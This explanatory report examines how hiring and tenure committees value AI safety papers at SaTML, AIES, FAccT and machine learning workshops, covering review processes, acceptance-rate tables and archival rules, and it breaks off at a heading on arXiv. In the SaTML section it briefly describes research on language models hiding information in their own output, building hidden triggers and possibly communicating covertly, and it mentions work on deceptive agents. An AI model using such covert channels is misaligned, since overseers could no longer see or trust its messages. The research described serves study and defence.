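# How academic hiring and tenure value AI safety papers at SaTML, AIES, FAccT and machine learning workshops

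## How computer science publishes research and judges candidates

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse, through faults or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Much of this work appears outside the main programmes of the large machine learning conferences. Some is published at smaller conferences on a single theme, such as SaTML, AIES and FAccT, and some at workshops, which are one-day or two-day meetings that run alongside a large conference but have their own organisers and reviewers. The choice of venue affects researchers who hope to become professors, because the academics who hire and promote consider where a paper appeared as well as its content.

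The career weight of a paper is how much it improves its author's chance of a job, tenure or promotion. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for safety papers, so any estimate must rely on indirect evidence. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how computer scientists publish and how universities choose their staff.

### Why conferences matter so much

In most sciences, researchers publish in journals and go to conferences to talk about their work. Computer scientists submit complete papers to conferences, where reviewers reject most of them and the organisers publish the rest in proceedings. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) mention acceptance rates below 20% and rank conference papers "on par with or preferred to journals" in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, a short note for deans and provosts. They wrote it for the Computing Research Association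 (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies.

The Computing Research Association's August 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, attributed the field's preference for conferences over journals to practical advantages. A conference paper reached print in about seven months, against one to two years for a journal article. It received four or five reviews rather than two or three, and its author had to present it to peers. The drawbacks were a tight page limit and little time for polishing. Theorists were a partial exception, since they traditionally expanded conference papers into journal articles.

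Those figures came from the National Academies' *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994), which also surveyed faculty. A substantial majority preferred conferences for intellectual impact, mostly because they were faster. The minority who favoured journals split almost evenly between three motives, one of which was recognition by the university. So even then, some computer scientists chose venues with readers outside their field in mind.

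Some of the reasons given in 1999 have weakened. ICML made attendance optional for authors in 2026, so a paper can enter its proceedings without anyone presenting it. NeurIPS (2026) now gives poster space to papers from journals. Both changes make conference and journal publication more alike. Conference organisers also struggle to find enough reviewers with the right expertise. But conferences are still selective, and people still treat a conference's name as a mark of quality.

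### Six conferences

Three large conferences dominate machine learning, and each one's main track is its principal peer-reviewed programme. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by its own foundation, first met in 1987 to discuss biological and artificial neural networks and now covers all of machine learning. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), run by the International Machine Learning Society, began in 1980 as a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University and also covers the whole field. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which has its own board, began in 2013 with a focus on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

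The specialised conferences are newer. IEEE, the engineering society, launched the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) in February 2023. Its first call for papers (Papernot, 2022, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*) covered attacks and defences, privacy, fairness and interpretability. Two professional societies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), started the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in 2018. It draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science. Its 2026 topics range from labour markets to the alignment and oversight of AI systems (AIES, 2026, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*). The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), also started in 2018, studies computing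 systems in their social setting. It excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", which leaves little room for safety papers about systems nobody has built yet.

### From submission to proceedings

Main-track review takes months. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September, twenty weeks later, as the date for decisions.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes how the conference reviews papers. Authors submit an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, not counting references and appendices. Reviewers grade its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then writes a first assessment to tell the authors which objections matter most. The authors answer in writing but may not revise the paper. The reviewers and the area chair discuss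 the paper with the authors, then among themselves. The area chair recommends a decision, and a senior area chair checks it against decisions on other papers.

Authors get one more page if their paper is accepted, and they prepare a final "camera-ready" version. NeurIPS makes the accepted paper's reviews public but keeps the reviewers anonymous. Authors may also leave a rejected paper on public view, but it does not count as a NeurIPS publication. A stranger who sees "NeurIPS" on a CV therefore knows, without opening the paper, that several people who work in machine learning examined it and that someone more senior chose it over others.

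### Archival and non-archival papers

A paper is archival when the organisers publish it in formal proceedings as the version of record, which normally bars its author from publishing it elsewhere. A non-archival paper is accepted and presented but not formally published, so its author may still submit it to another venue. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*).

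Suppose a doctoral student finishes a paper in early May 2026 on how a language model represents false statements internally. The student submits it to the NeurIPS main track on 6 May and, two days later, to a safety workshop, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML. The workshop covers the inner workings of neural networks, and its organisers welcome "work at any stage" (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). NeurIPS allows both submissions because the workshop is non-archival. The organisers accept the paper on 12 June, and in July the student presents a poster in Seoul and collects comments, more than two months before the NeurIPS decision.

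If NeurIPS accepts the paper in September, it becomes archival and the student has a main-track publication. If NeurIPS rejects it, the student can still submit it to ICML after presenting the poster in Seoul, because ICML does not count a workshop without published proceedings as prior publication. If the student had instead published the paper in FAccT's archival track, the ACM would hold the version of record and ICML would refuse a substantially similar submission.

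Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to keep papers from the main NeurIPS conference out of the workshops, and to discourage the presentation of finished machine learning work in general. An author can expand a workshop paper into a main-track paper, but one who starts with the main track cannot count on presenting the work at a workshop afterwards.

FAccT and AIES also have a non-archival option, because legal scholars and social scientists often need a journal article and some journals will not consider work that has already appeared in proceedings. FAccT lets authors choose, when they submit, to have only an abstract in the proceedings. AIES asks for a one-page abstract and a link to the full paper that will work for at least two years. Both conferences review these papers exactly as they review archival ones. "Non-archival" on a CV can therefore mean either an early result from a workshop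 or a finished paper that passed full conference review, and a hurried reader may not notice which.

### How a department hires

A tenure-track post is an academic job that leads to a permanent position after a review of several years' work. Searches differ between universities, but in computer science they usually begin with an advertisement that draws many applications. Each application includes a CV, research and teaching statements, and the names of referees. A committee of professors sorts the applications, with only minutes for each candidate. Most of the professors work in other areas of computer science. They see titles, co-authors and venue names, and a member from the candidate's area might open a paper or two.

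*Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the CRA's fuller guidance on evaluation, links this to the field's growing breadth and the amount researchers publish. As a result, some peers cannot read a candidate's work fully and critically, and more of them resort to counting. Candidates also now arrive with longer records. In 2024, 33% of new assistant professors had completed a postdoc, a temporary research job after the doctorate, up from 15% in 2018.

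The committee next reads letters of recommendation, of which Amato and colleagues consider about three enough. At this stage the writers usually include the candidate's own supervisor, who knows the papers well and has good reason to praise them. A letter writer can explain that a workshop paper opened a new line of research, but this helps only if the application has passed the first sort. The committee then draws up a short list and invites a few people to campus, where they give a talk and meet the faculty one by one. The faculty vote and the dean approves an offer. By then the department has heard the candidate explain the work in person, and the venue names probably matter less than they did at the first sort.

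### How a university decides on tenure

Tenure review comes several years later and involves more people. The candidate assembles a dossier with a CV, selected papers, statements and evidence of teaching. Some departments, such as the one at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, also want citation counts (*Computer Science Department RPT Document*, 2020). The department then asks senior researchers at other institutions for external letters, confidential assessments of the candidate's work.

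External letter writers are the evaluators most likely to read a candidate's papers carefully. The CRA's 1999 memo called letters from peers the main direct means of assessing impact. It called venue quality indirect evidence, "useful, but not definitive", because a paper's quality doesn't always match that of its venue. Amato and colleagues kept that phrase in 2025. They recommend four or five letters for a promotion, and they want departments to send each writer a few representative papers so that the writer judges those instead of counting the rest. The Computing Community Consortium reported that an earlier CRA committee, which interviewed more than 75 heads of academic and industrial units, also urged evaluators to emphasise a few strong publications or artifacts. Under such advice, a long list of workshop papers adds little to a case, though one influential workshop paper could be among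 the few that the letter writers read.

Next, a committee of the department's own professors weighs the dossier and the letters and makes a recommendation, and the chair commonly adds a letter. Colleagues in neighbouring areas may read a paper, but they rely on the external letters to judge its standing in the field. The case then goes to a college committee, whose members may be chemists or historians, and on to the dean and the university's senior officers. Hardly anyone at these levels can judge a machine learning paper or be expected to know the conferences, and departments plainly worry about this. Swarthmore's computer scientists put the 1999 memo into tenure dossiers to explain conference publication, according to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*. The dean at Florida State University asked for a similar explanation.

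Venue therefore matters most to the readers furthest from the work, who rely on others to judge it. A historian on a college committee has no opinion of NeurIPS or SaTML until a chair or letter writer supplies one. Explaining NeurIPS is routine, but SaTML began only in 2023, so someone has to write an explanation of it, and a candidate whose chair doesn't do so is at a disadvantage.

### Three separate questions

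People who disagree about the worth of a workshop or SaTML paper may be addressing different questions. One is whether the paper counts at all, which is largely a matter of definition. Under the Colorado Springs criteria, for instance, a refereed publication must have had several formal written reviews before acceptance and publication. A workshop paper may have had such reviews without being published.

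How much a paper counts depends on who evaluates it. A refereed FAccT paper may impress an external reviewer in the same field but mean little to a theorist sorting CVs.

A paper's career value also depends on whether it displaced another that would have counted more. A workshop paper that later enters a main track displaces very little, perhaps a few weeks of work. An archival paper at a specialised conference is a bigger commitment because the same research can't then be published in a main track. Suppose a main-track paper has career weight *m* and a chance *p* of acceptance, while a specialised-conference paper has weight *s* and chance *q*. If there is time for only one submission, the main track is better for the author's career when *pm* is greater than *qs*. With invented chances of 25% and 40%, the main-track paper would have to be worth more than 1.6 times as much as the specialised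 one to be the better choice.

The choice also depends on how much time an author has. An author who loses nothing by resubmitting after a rejection should try the main track first whenever *m* exceeds *s* at all, because the specialised conference will still be there next year. A student who applies for jobs this autumn can't wait that long. Submitting the same paper to SaTML can therefore be a sensible choice for that student but a poor one for an assistant professor with four years left before tenure.

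## How selective SaTML, AIES and FAccT are

The 25% and 40% acceptance rates in that comparison were made up, and the real rates are closer together. FAccT and AIES now accept about a third of submissions, while main tracks usually accept 20 to 30%. Acceptance rates matter because academics, including Amato and colleagues, quote them to outsiders as a sign of quality.

### FAccT

Authors submit anonymous papers to FAccT in January, of up to 14 pages excluding references. The programme chairs first desk-reject (turn down without review) any paper that breaks the rules on matters such as length or anonymity. Each remaining paper goes to three reviewers and an area chair. In 2026, authors saw their reviews in February and had three days to reply in at most 5,000 characters. The reviewers and area chair then discussed the paper in private, and the area chair wrote up the decision and the reasons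 for it.

Before 2026, papers could only be accepted or rejected. That year the chairs added "revise and resubmit", which journals have long used. If an area chair sent a paper back, its authors had three and a half weeks and one extra page to revise it, and could attach a letter explaining their changes. The review team then had just over a week to judge the new version.

FAccT (2026) accepted 325 of 985 submissions, or 33%. The chairs desk-rejected 52 papers. At the first decision, area chairs accepted 109 and sent 304 back, and about 520 went no further. The area chairs later accepted 216 of the 304 (71%), and these made up two thirds of all accepted papers.

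FAccT's acceptance rate was 26.8% in 2025 and 24.1% in 2024 (FAccT, 2025). The revision round probably explains much of the jump in 2026. In 2025 there was no clear consensus on 150 papers, and at least one programme chair had to read the reviews and discussion of each before accepting or rejecting it. In 2026 an area chair could give a promising but flawed paper more time. At the 2025 rate, FAccT would have accepted about 264 of the 985 papers. That would have meant accepting only half of those it sent back for revision. But we can't know how many of them would have got in under the old rules, and the rate had already risen by almost three points in 2025 without a revision round. The chairs in both years credited the quality of submissions, and the 2026 chairs also credited the new round.

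The 2026 chairs warned authors that making the requested changes is necessary for acceptance but may not be enough, since revision can make a paper less coherent or an old flaw more obvious. They also admitted that the review process was under strain. They had 640 reviewers, down from almost 700 the year before, for about 170 more papers, and some reviews lacked enough detail to be useful.

Safety papers fit most naturally into evaluation, FAccT's largest area, with 115 of the 325 papers. Another 30 papers are on law and policy and 30 on normative questions. The topics in FAccT's call include red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety".

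FAccT's non-archival option is mainly for authors in fields such as philosophy and law, who build their careers on articles in philosophy journals or law reviews. FAccT publishes these papers as abstracts, with a link to the full text if the authors want one. Authors can't switch options after submitting. In 2025 only 11 of the 217 papers that stayed in the programme were non-archival, so a FAccT entry on a CV is nearly always a full archival paper.

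### AIES

AIES began in 2018 as a small meeting alongside AAAI's main conference. *The Program Guide for the Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference* (2025) counts 57 papers in that first programme in its welcome message but 61 in its table of past years, so the early counts may be slightly off. Growth was slow until 2023, but by 2025 submissions had risen from 237 to 748 and acceptances from 68 to 238.

AIES has fewer reviewing stages than FAccT. For the 2026 meeting, authors registered an abstract by 14 May and submitted a paper of up to ten two-column pages by 21 May. Authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The reviewers come from a programme committee that had 690 members in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Decisions were due on 16 July, eight weeks after the paper deadline, and the timetable has no stage for authors to answer reviews or revise.

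AIES has a single format for full papers, whether they report an experiment or make a philosophical argument. AAAI publishes the proceedings, which filled almost 3,000 pages in 2025 (AAAI, 2025). They include student abstracts, so not every entry is a full paper. The chairs assign papers to talks or posters to make a coherent programme, and say that neither is more prestigious.

AIES is more flexible than FAccT about when authors can submit non-archival papers. FAccT normally refuses work that is under review elsewhere, but AIES will consider a paper already under review at a journal if the authors choose the non-archival option, so a philosopher can present work there before the journal decides.

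AIES accepted 31.8% of reviewed papers in 2025 and 28.7% of submissions in 2023. By acceptance rate, 2025 was therefore not its most selective year, although the conference chairs called that year's selection "the most competitive" to date. The 2025 figure excludes what the programme chairs call "a handful" of desk rejections, but it would take about 80 to bring the rate down to the 2023 level.

### SaTML

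People who studied attacks on machine learning systems published partly at machine learning conferences and partly at security conferences, and SaTML's founders wanted to bring them together. Papernot's first call for papers, in 2022, included the aim of developing "a unified, coherent scientific community". Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, reported that by the second meeting Papernot was pleased that a community first assembled at workshops and other conferences had "its own home".

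The conference takes three kinds of paper. Research papers present new work, evidence or ideas in up to 12 pages, excluding references and appendices. Systematisation of knowledge papers, labelled "SoK", have the same limit and organise what a field already knows or test one of its long-held beliefs. Position papers argue for a view in 5 to 12 pages.

The SoK format comes from computer security. *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* is part of an online catalogue that also covers the leading security conferences. A security professor will recognise the label on a CV, but a machine learning professor may mistake the paper for an ordinary survey.

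IEEE SaTML's *Program* for 2026 placed position papers in the same sessions as research papers. In one position paper, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi of Microsoft argued that a language model can hide information in its own output and recover it when someone feeds that output back in. They built hidden triggers that work this way and discussed whether models could use the same channel to communicate covertly. The paper addresses a safety question, and SaTML reviewed it as a security paper.

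IEEE SaTML's *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes two rounds of reviewing for the 2025 meeting. Each paper first gets two reviews. If the chairs conclude from these that it has no chance of acceptance, they reject it about five weeks after the deadline to spare other reviewers the work. The remaining papers go on to a two-week discussion in which authors exchange anonymous messages with reviewers and, unlike at NeurIPS, can revise the paper.

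The chairs then accept the paper, reject it or, in a limited number of cases, invite a major revision, which the same reviewers judge. SaTML has allowed major revisions since its first meeting. For most papers the whole process took 11 weeks, a little over half the time NeurIPS takes. IEEE publishes all accepted papers in its proceedings, and at least one author must normally come and present.

SaTML has an unusual rule that if another conference has rejected a paper, its authors must attach the reviews from the last submission, unedited apart from names, and explain how they responded. The deadlines for the 2025 and 2026 meetings both fell in the last week of September. NeurIPS's 2026 decisions were due at the same time of year, so if SaTML keeps to its calendar, an author can submit a paper there within days of a NeurIPS rejection, and SaTML's reviewers will see the NeurIPS reviews.

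SaTML's selectivity is hard to establish. Wyllie counted 34 published papers in 2024 but gave no number of submissions. For 2025, Curran Associates' *2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML 2025)* (2025) lists printed proceedings of 1,026 pages. If papers averaged 15 to 20 pages with their references and appendices, the proceedings would contain roughly 50 to 70. This is a guess at the number of papers published, and the number rejected can't be worked out from it.

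| Conference | Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33.0% |
| FAccT | 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| FAccT | 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| AIES | 2025 | 748 | 238 | 31.8% |
| AIES | 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32.1% |
| AIES | 2023 | 237 | 68 | 28.7% |
| AIES | 2022 | 235 | 79 | 33.6% |
| AIES | 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38.1% |
| AIES | 2020 | 211 | 71 | 33.6% |
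| AIES | 2019 | 220 | 70 | 31.8% |
| AIES | 2018 | 162 | 61 | 37.7% |
| SaTML | 2024 | no figure | 34 | no figure |

The FAccT rates for 2025 and 2026 count desk-rejected papers as submissions. The AIES rate for 2025 does not.

### Comparison with the main tracks

ICML's acceptance rate has ranged from 21.5% to 27.9% since 2018, according to a forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025). In 2025 ICML accepted 3,260 of 12,107 papers, or 26.9%, according to an email from the organisers quoted in the post. ICLR (2025) accepted 3,704 of 11,603, or 32%, up from 31% the year before.

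On average, the specialised conferences are not much easier to get into than the general machine learning conferences. AIES had almost the same acceptance rate as ICLR in 2025. In 2024, FAccT accepted a smaller share of submissions than ICLR or ICML, whose rate was 27.5%. A committee that ranked venues by acceptance rate alone would have put FAccT first that year, and few machine learning professors would agree with that order.

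Security conferences accept a smaller share of submissions than SaTML, AIES or FAccT. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading security conference, accepted 17.8% in 2024 and about 12% in 2019, according to zhangzhangup's list *Computer Security Conference Acceptance Rate*. A professor used to such rates may consider an acceptance rate of a third lax, and candidates with SaTML papers are especially likely to meet professors from security.

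The real rates also change the earlier calculation about where to submit. ICML's 26.9% acceptance rate excludes desk rejections, and FAccT's 2026 rate, calculated the same way, is 34.8%. For an author with time for only one submission, ICML is the better choice if a paper there is worth more than about 1.3 times as much as a FAccT paper, rather than 1.6 times. ICLR would be a better choice than AIES if it carried any more career weight.

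But an average is a poor guide to a particular paper's chances. A study of how a city uses a welfare algorithm probably has a better chance at FAccT than at ICML, where reviewers might ask what the technical contribution is. A new training method would probably have a better chance at ICML. For many safety papers, fit with the reviewers likely matters more than a difference of eight points.

### What moves an acceptance rate

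A conference can have a lower acceptance rate without publishing better papers. Suppose two conferences apply the same standard, and each accepts the 300 submissions that meet it. If one receives 1,000 submissions and the other receives those plus 1,000 weak ones, the first accepts 30% and the second 15%, though their proceedings are equally good.

A conference's acceptance rate can fall because its reputation has improved. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) received 694 submissions in 2024 and 1,311 in 2025, not counting desk rejections. Its organizers could only speculate about the cause, but they noted that Chinese rankings had just promoted NDSS to the top tier and that Chinese authors seemed to be submitting many more papers. If the number of good papers doesn't grow as fast as the total, such a promotion lowers the acceptance rate, and the conference then appears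 to have earned its new rank.

A small conference may attract specialists' best work or papers that NeurIPS has just rejected, and its acceptance rate could be the same in both cases. SaTML's rule about earlier reviews suggests that its organisers expect at least some rejected papers.

Desk rejections are a smaller problem. Excluding them raises FAccT's 2026 acceptance rate from 33.0% to 34.8%. IEEE S&P (2017) reported accepting 60 of 419 papers for its 2017 meeting, or 14.3%, while zhangzhangup's list divides the same 60 by 457 and gets 13%. Differences this small matter only when comparing conferences with similar acceptance rates, though people do make such comparisons.

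Revision rounds have a larger effect. FAccT's 2026 acceptance rate was 11% at the first decision and 33% at the last. The Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), which publishes its papers in a journal with several issues a year, shows the same effect. For the first issue of 2026, PETS lists 144 new submissions and resubmissions, of which reviewers accepted 22, or 15%. They also accepted all eight papers already under revision, which raises the official rate to 20%.

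Some conferences carry revised papers over from one year to the next. IEEE S&P's *Program Committee Chairs Report* (2021) gives an acceptance rate of 12.08%, which includes 20 papers that the previous year's committee had accepted after revision. Without them, the rate would be about 10%.

A conference that asks for changes usually accepts the revised paper. *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reports that NDSS accepted 87.3% of its major revisions in 2025, so FAccT's 71% is fairly strict. Accepting revised papers doesn't necessarily lower the standard, since an extra month of work may well make a paper better than one that was barely accepted at the first attempt. USENIX dropped major revisions from its 2026 security conference, so a change in its acceptance rate that year might have little to do with the quality of the papers.

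### What a committee can infer from the rate

FAccT and AIES accept about a third of submissions after anonymous review. *Publishing in a Cybersecurity/Cryptography Conference* (2022), a blog post, criticises conferences that accept papers to cover their costs, and a sceptical dean can rule out that FAccT and AIES are among them. The dean can also be fairly confident that a FAccT paper passed review by several people who know its subject.

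The committee can't tell from the acceptance rate whether a FAccT paper would have got into ICML. The two conferences have different reviewers, who look for different things, and a paper on liability law has no obvious place in ICML's main track. The committee also can't use the rate to distinguish the best paper at a conference from the weakest one accepted. A gap of five or ten percentage points between two conferences is weak evidence about which has the better papers, because a revision round or a change in who submits can produce a gap that large.

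A department chair explaining these venues in a tenure case would do better to describe the review process than to quote an acceptance rate. At FAccT, three reviewers and an area chair assess each paper, and most papers accepted in 2026 had a second review after revision. The department chair would need submission totals from SaTML's organisers to calculate its acceptance rate, but can say that reviewers questioned the authors for two weeks and that IEEE published the paper.

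## How safety workshops review and publish papers

The organisers of each workshop choose its page limits and standard of review, within a few rules set by the host conference. This makes workshops harder for a department chair to explain than FAccT, where the chair can reuse an explanation of the review process from one candidate to the next.

### From proposal to posters

A few researchers who want a day devoted to their subject propose a workshop to the conference. The proposal, two pages for ICML and up to five for NeurIPS, describes the topic, the speakers and the organisers' experience. The *Workshop organization guide*, one organiser's advice to newcomers, recommends signing up speakers a month before the deadline so that the event looks ready to run.

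According to the guide, conferences accept 30 to 60% of workshop proposals, but competition has increased a lot since it was written. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%. ICML accepted 44 of 247, or 18%, and had received about 150 the year before.

Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, explain that ICML's two workshop chairs selected all the workshops themselves. One of them read each proposal and rejected any with a clear shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers or an unworkable schedule. The chairs thought all of the roughly 70 remaining proposals would have made great workshops. They then compared proposals on similar topics side by side and chose the final list over several video calls, partly on personal taste.

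Getting a workshop proposal accepted at ICML is therefore harder than getting a paper into the main track, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. Getting a paper into a workshop is much easier, since workshops generally accept 50 to 90% of submissions, according to the guide. Running a NeurIPS workshop and presenting a poster at one are very different achievements, though both appear on a CV as "NeurIPS workshop".

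Once the conference has approved a workshop, the organisers issue a call for papers. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the submission deadline and required decisions by 29 September. Wang (2026), in *[CFP] AI-Native Academia @ NeurIPS 2026 (deadline Aug 29)*, announced a workshop with these dates and a 10 October deadline for final versions. This gives reviewers at most a month, compared with the twenty weeks that NeurIPS allows for its main track.

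Zamzmi and colleagues ask organisers to plan for three reviews per paper, with no reviewer taking more than three papers. A guide by one workshop organiser treats reviewing as optional. Some workshops check only that a paper is on topic and has real content, and accept about 90% of submissions. The organiser prefers three reviews and usually accepts a paper if two reviewers favour it. If only one does, the organisers read the reviews closely and decide. They may overrule a reviewer who objects to weak experiments if the idea is new and relevant, because "Workshop papers are not conference papers (yet)".

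Most authors present posters at the workshop, and the guide recommends at least two hours for these. Invited talks fill much of the remaining time. Organisers may also choose a few of the stronger papers for talks, so a contributed talk at a workshop, unlike a talk at AIES, usually means the paper was selected a second time.

The two conferences regulate workshops to different degrees. ICML leaves several matters to organisers that NeurIPS settles for them.

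| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 102 of 454 | 44 of 247 |
| Who assessed proposals | workshop chairs and 353 reviewers | two workshop chairs |
| Suggested deadline for papers | 29 August | 24 April |
| Deadline for decisions on papers | 29 September | 15 May |
| Reviews per paper | organisers plan for three | no rule in the call |
| Archival status | all non-archival | no rule in the call |
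| Work already published | none from conferences in machine learning or related fields | no rule in the call |

Workshops have some leeway even under firm rules. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop promised decisions on 12 June, four weeks after ICML's deadline, so ICML either moved the date or didn't enforce it. At NeurIPS 2025, a workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences accepted short versions of papers already published elsewhere, such as in a physics journal, according to its *Submission instructions and review process*. A workshop paper on a CV is therefore usually early work but may summarize a finished project.

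To avoid conflicts of interest, NeurIPS also bars organisers and their doctoral students and postdocs from submitting papers to the organisers' own workshop. This is awkward in a small field, where a student's supervisor may organise the workshop that best suits the student's paper.

### Safety workshops from 2016 to 2026

Safety workshops at the large machine learning conferences began in the mid-2010s. ICML hosted "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" in 2016, NeurIPS hosted "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in 2017, and ICLR hosted "Safe Machine Learning" in 2019. The ICLR workshop covered how to specify what a system should do, make it robust and check that it behaves as intended. These workshops let safety researchers meet at conferences where few others worked on their problems.

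The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 was more explicit about the dangers that concerned its organisers. They believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. They asked for papers in four areas:

- robustness, or making systems resistant to attack;
- monitoring, which included interpretability and the detection of hidden triggers that suddenly change a model's behaviour;
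- alignment, or building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify;
- systemic safety, or using machine learning against wider risks, for example in cyberdefence.

The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained well how their work related to existential risk. For the second half, an entry had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it. Workshop awards usually carry little or no money, so these prizes gave authors a strong incentive to include a discussion that main-track reviewers would probably have told them to cut. FAccT excludes purely hypothetical concerns, so its reviewers would have been no more receptive.

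Later workshops have mostly been narrower. Mechanistic interpretability had its own workshop at ICML in 2024 and at NeurIPS in 2025, before the 2026 meeting in Seoul. NeurIPS hosted one on safe generative AI in 2024, and ICML hosted one on technical AI governance in 2025. Conference policy encourages this. ICML's 2026 call gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic of broad interest that would not distinguish a proposal from others, and recommends something more like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts".

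Four of the 44 workshops at ICML 2026 have "safety", "alignment" or "interpretability" in their titles, and a fifth is on technical AI governance research. At NeurIPS 2026, five of the 102 workshops have one of those three words in their titles. Titles are only a rough guide, since one of those five is about child safety and the count leaves out "Who Verifies the Agents?", which is clearly relevant. Even so, safety is a small part of both programmes, which have many more workshops on AI agents and on scientific applications.

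Workshops differ in what they ask of authors. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited new methods and tools, applications, evaluations and theory for its 2026 meeting. Another ICML workshop that year, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, covered how to understand and guarantee the performance of large general-purpose models. It accepted "tiny" papers of up to two pages, short papers of up to four and long papers of up to eight, excluding references and appendices. According to ICML, a third workshop aimed to connect safety researchers, who often study a model on its own, with people in policy who study what happens when whole populations use it.

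A workshop paper can report a single experiment in two pages. ICLR workshops have a category for tiny and short papers that present, for example, a modest theoretical result or a re-analysis of a published paper. ICLR does not allow AI-generated papers in this category, though authors may use AI for assistance. CVs rarely give a paper's length, so a two-page note and an eight-page study from the same workshop look alike.

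Readers also can't easily look up how selective a workshop was. NeurIPS requires the organisers of a returning workshop to report its past submissions, acceptances and attendance, but they do so in their new proposal, which outsiders don't normally see. The submission website usually shows only the accepted papers, so outsiders can often count those but can't calculate the acceptance rate.

Workshops also have little chance to build a reputation like a conference's, because a professor who learns what one is may never see its name again. ICML prefers the first or second edition of a theme to a long-running series, because it wants to give new groups a turn. NeurIPS neither favours nor penalises a series, but according to the guide, it turned down its second-largest workshop, on Bayesian deep learning, in 2020 for being too similar to the 2019 edition. NeurIPS 2026 has no workshop called "Mechanistic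 Interpretability", though the programme includes "Interpretability as a Science" and "Interpretability for Discovery".

### Submitting one paper twice

Researchers submitted "Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap" to the ICLR 2025 main track on 27 September 2024 and to the safe generative AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024 on 13 October. The paper is about training a language model to represent itself and others more similarly, in the hope of making it less deceptive.

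Conferences forbid submitting a paper to two main tracks at once, mainly because both might publish it in their proceedings and two sets of reviewers would spend weeks on it. Submitting to a non-archival workshop avoids duplicate publication, and the workshop's short reviews add little work for reviewers.

Researchers often submit the same paper to several workshops as well as a conference, since each has a different audience. This is legitimate, but it can inflate a publication list. If a candidate lists three workshop versions of one paper without grouping them, a committee member who counts entries will give the paper three times the credit.

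Some computer vision conferences are stricter and count a peer-reviewed workshop paper as a prior publication if it is longer than four pages, which is one reason so many workshops offer a four-page format. An author who hopes to publish work on the safety of image models at one of these conferences therefore needs to keep the workshop version to four pages or fewer. Outside NeurIPS, some workshops publish full-length papers in formal proceedings and leave out only extended abstracts, so authors need to check a workshop's policy before they submit.

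Submitting a paper to both the main track and a workshop of the same conference is more complicated. The NeuroAI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024, which was not about safety, encouraged authors to send it short versions of papers they had also submitted to the main conference. The guide advises organisers to set their deadlines after the main track's decisions to attract papers it has rejected. The 2026 NeurIPS calendar ruled this out in practice, because main-track decisions were due only five days before workshops had to notify authors. Authors therefore had to submit to a workshop in August, before they knew the main track's decision. If the main track then rejected their paper, they might still have a workshop poster to present in December.

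### What a workshop paper leaves behind

NeurIPS requires workshops that take papers to use OpenReview, a website many machine learning conferences use for submissions and reviews. After the event, an accepted paper often has a public OpenReview page with the workshop's name, the authors' names and a PDF. But Zamzmi and colleagues let the organisers decide whether to post papers there, elsewhere or not at all. Some workshops put PDFs on their own websites, which may disappear when the organisers move on.

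Databases cover these papers unevenly. The organiser who wrote the guide usually promises authors that "no submission will be indexed nor have archival proceedings", because some worry that a formal record would stop them from publishing the work later. DBLP, the standard computer science bibliography, mainly covers journals and published proceedings, so it generally doesn't list a paper that exists only on OpenReview. Google Scholar covers more of the web and may find the PDF.

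Most safety researchers also post their papers on arXiv, an online archive of preprints (papers made public before or without peer review). Google Scholar is designed to combine all versions of a paper into one entry with one citation count. A workshop paper with 200 citations is therefore often listed as an arXiv preprint, and nobody can tell how many of the people citing it found it through the workshop. If a conference later publishes the paper, the conference's name usually replaces arXiv's on the entry. If the title changed between versions, Google Scholar may list them as separate works and split the citations.

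Citations can thus show a committee that a paper has been influential without visibly crediting the workshop. They also make the arXiv version the one that matters for a workshop paper's long-term record, but arXiv has become harder to use for some kinds of paper.

### arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers

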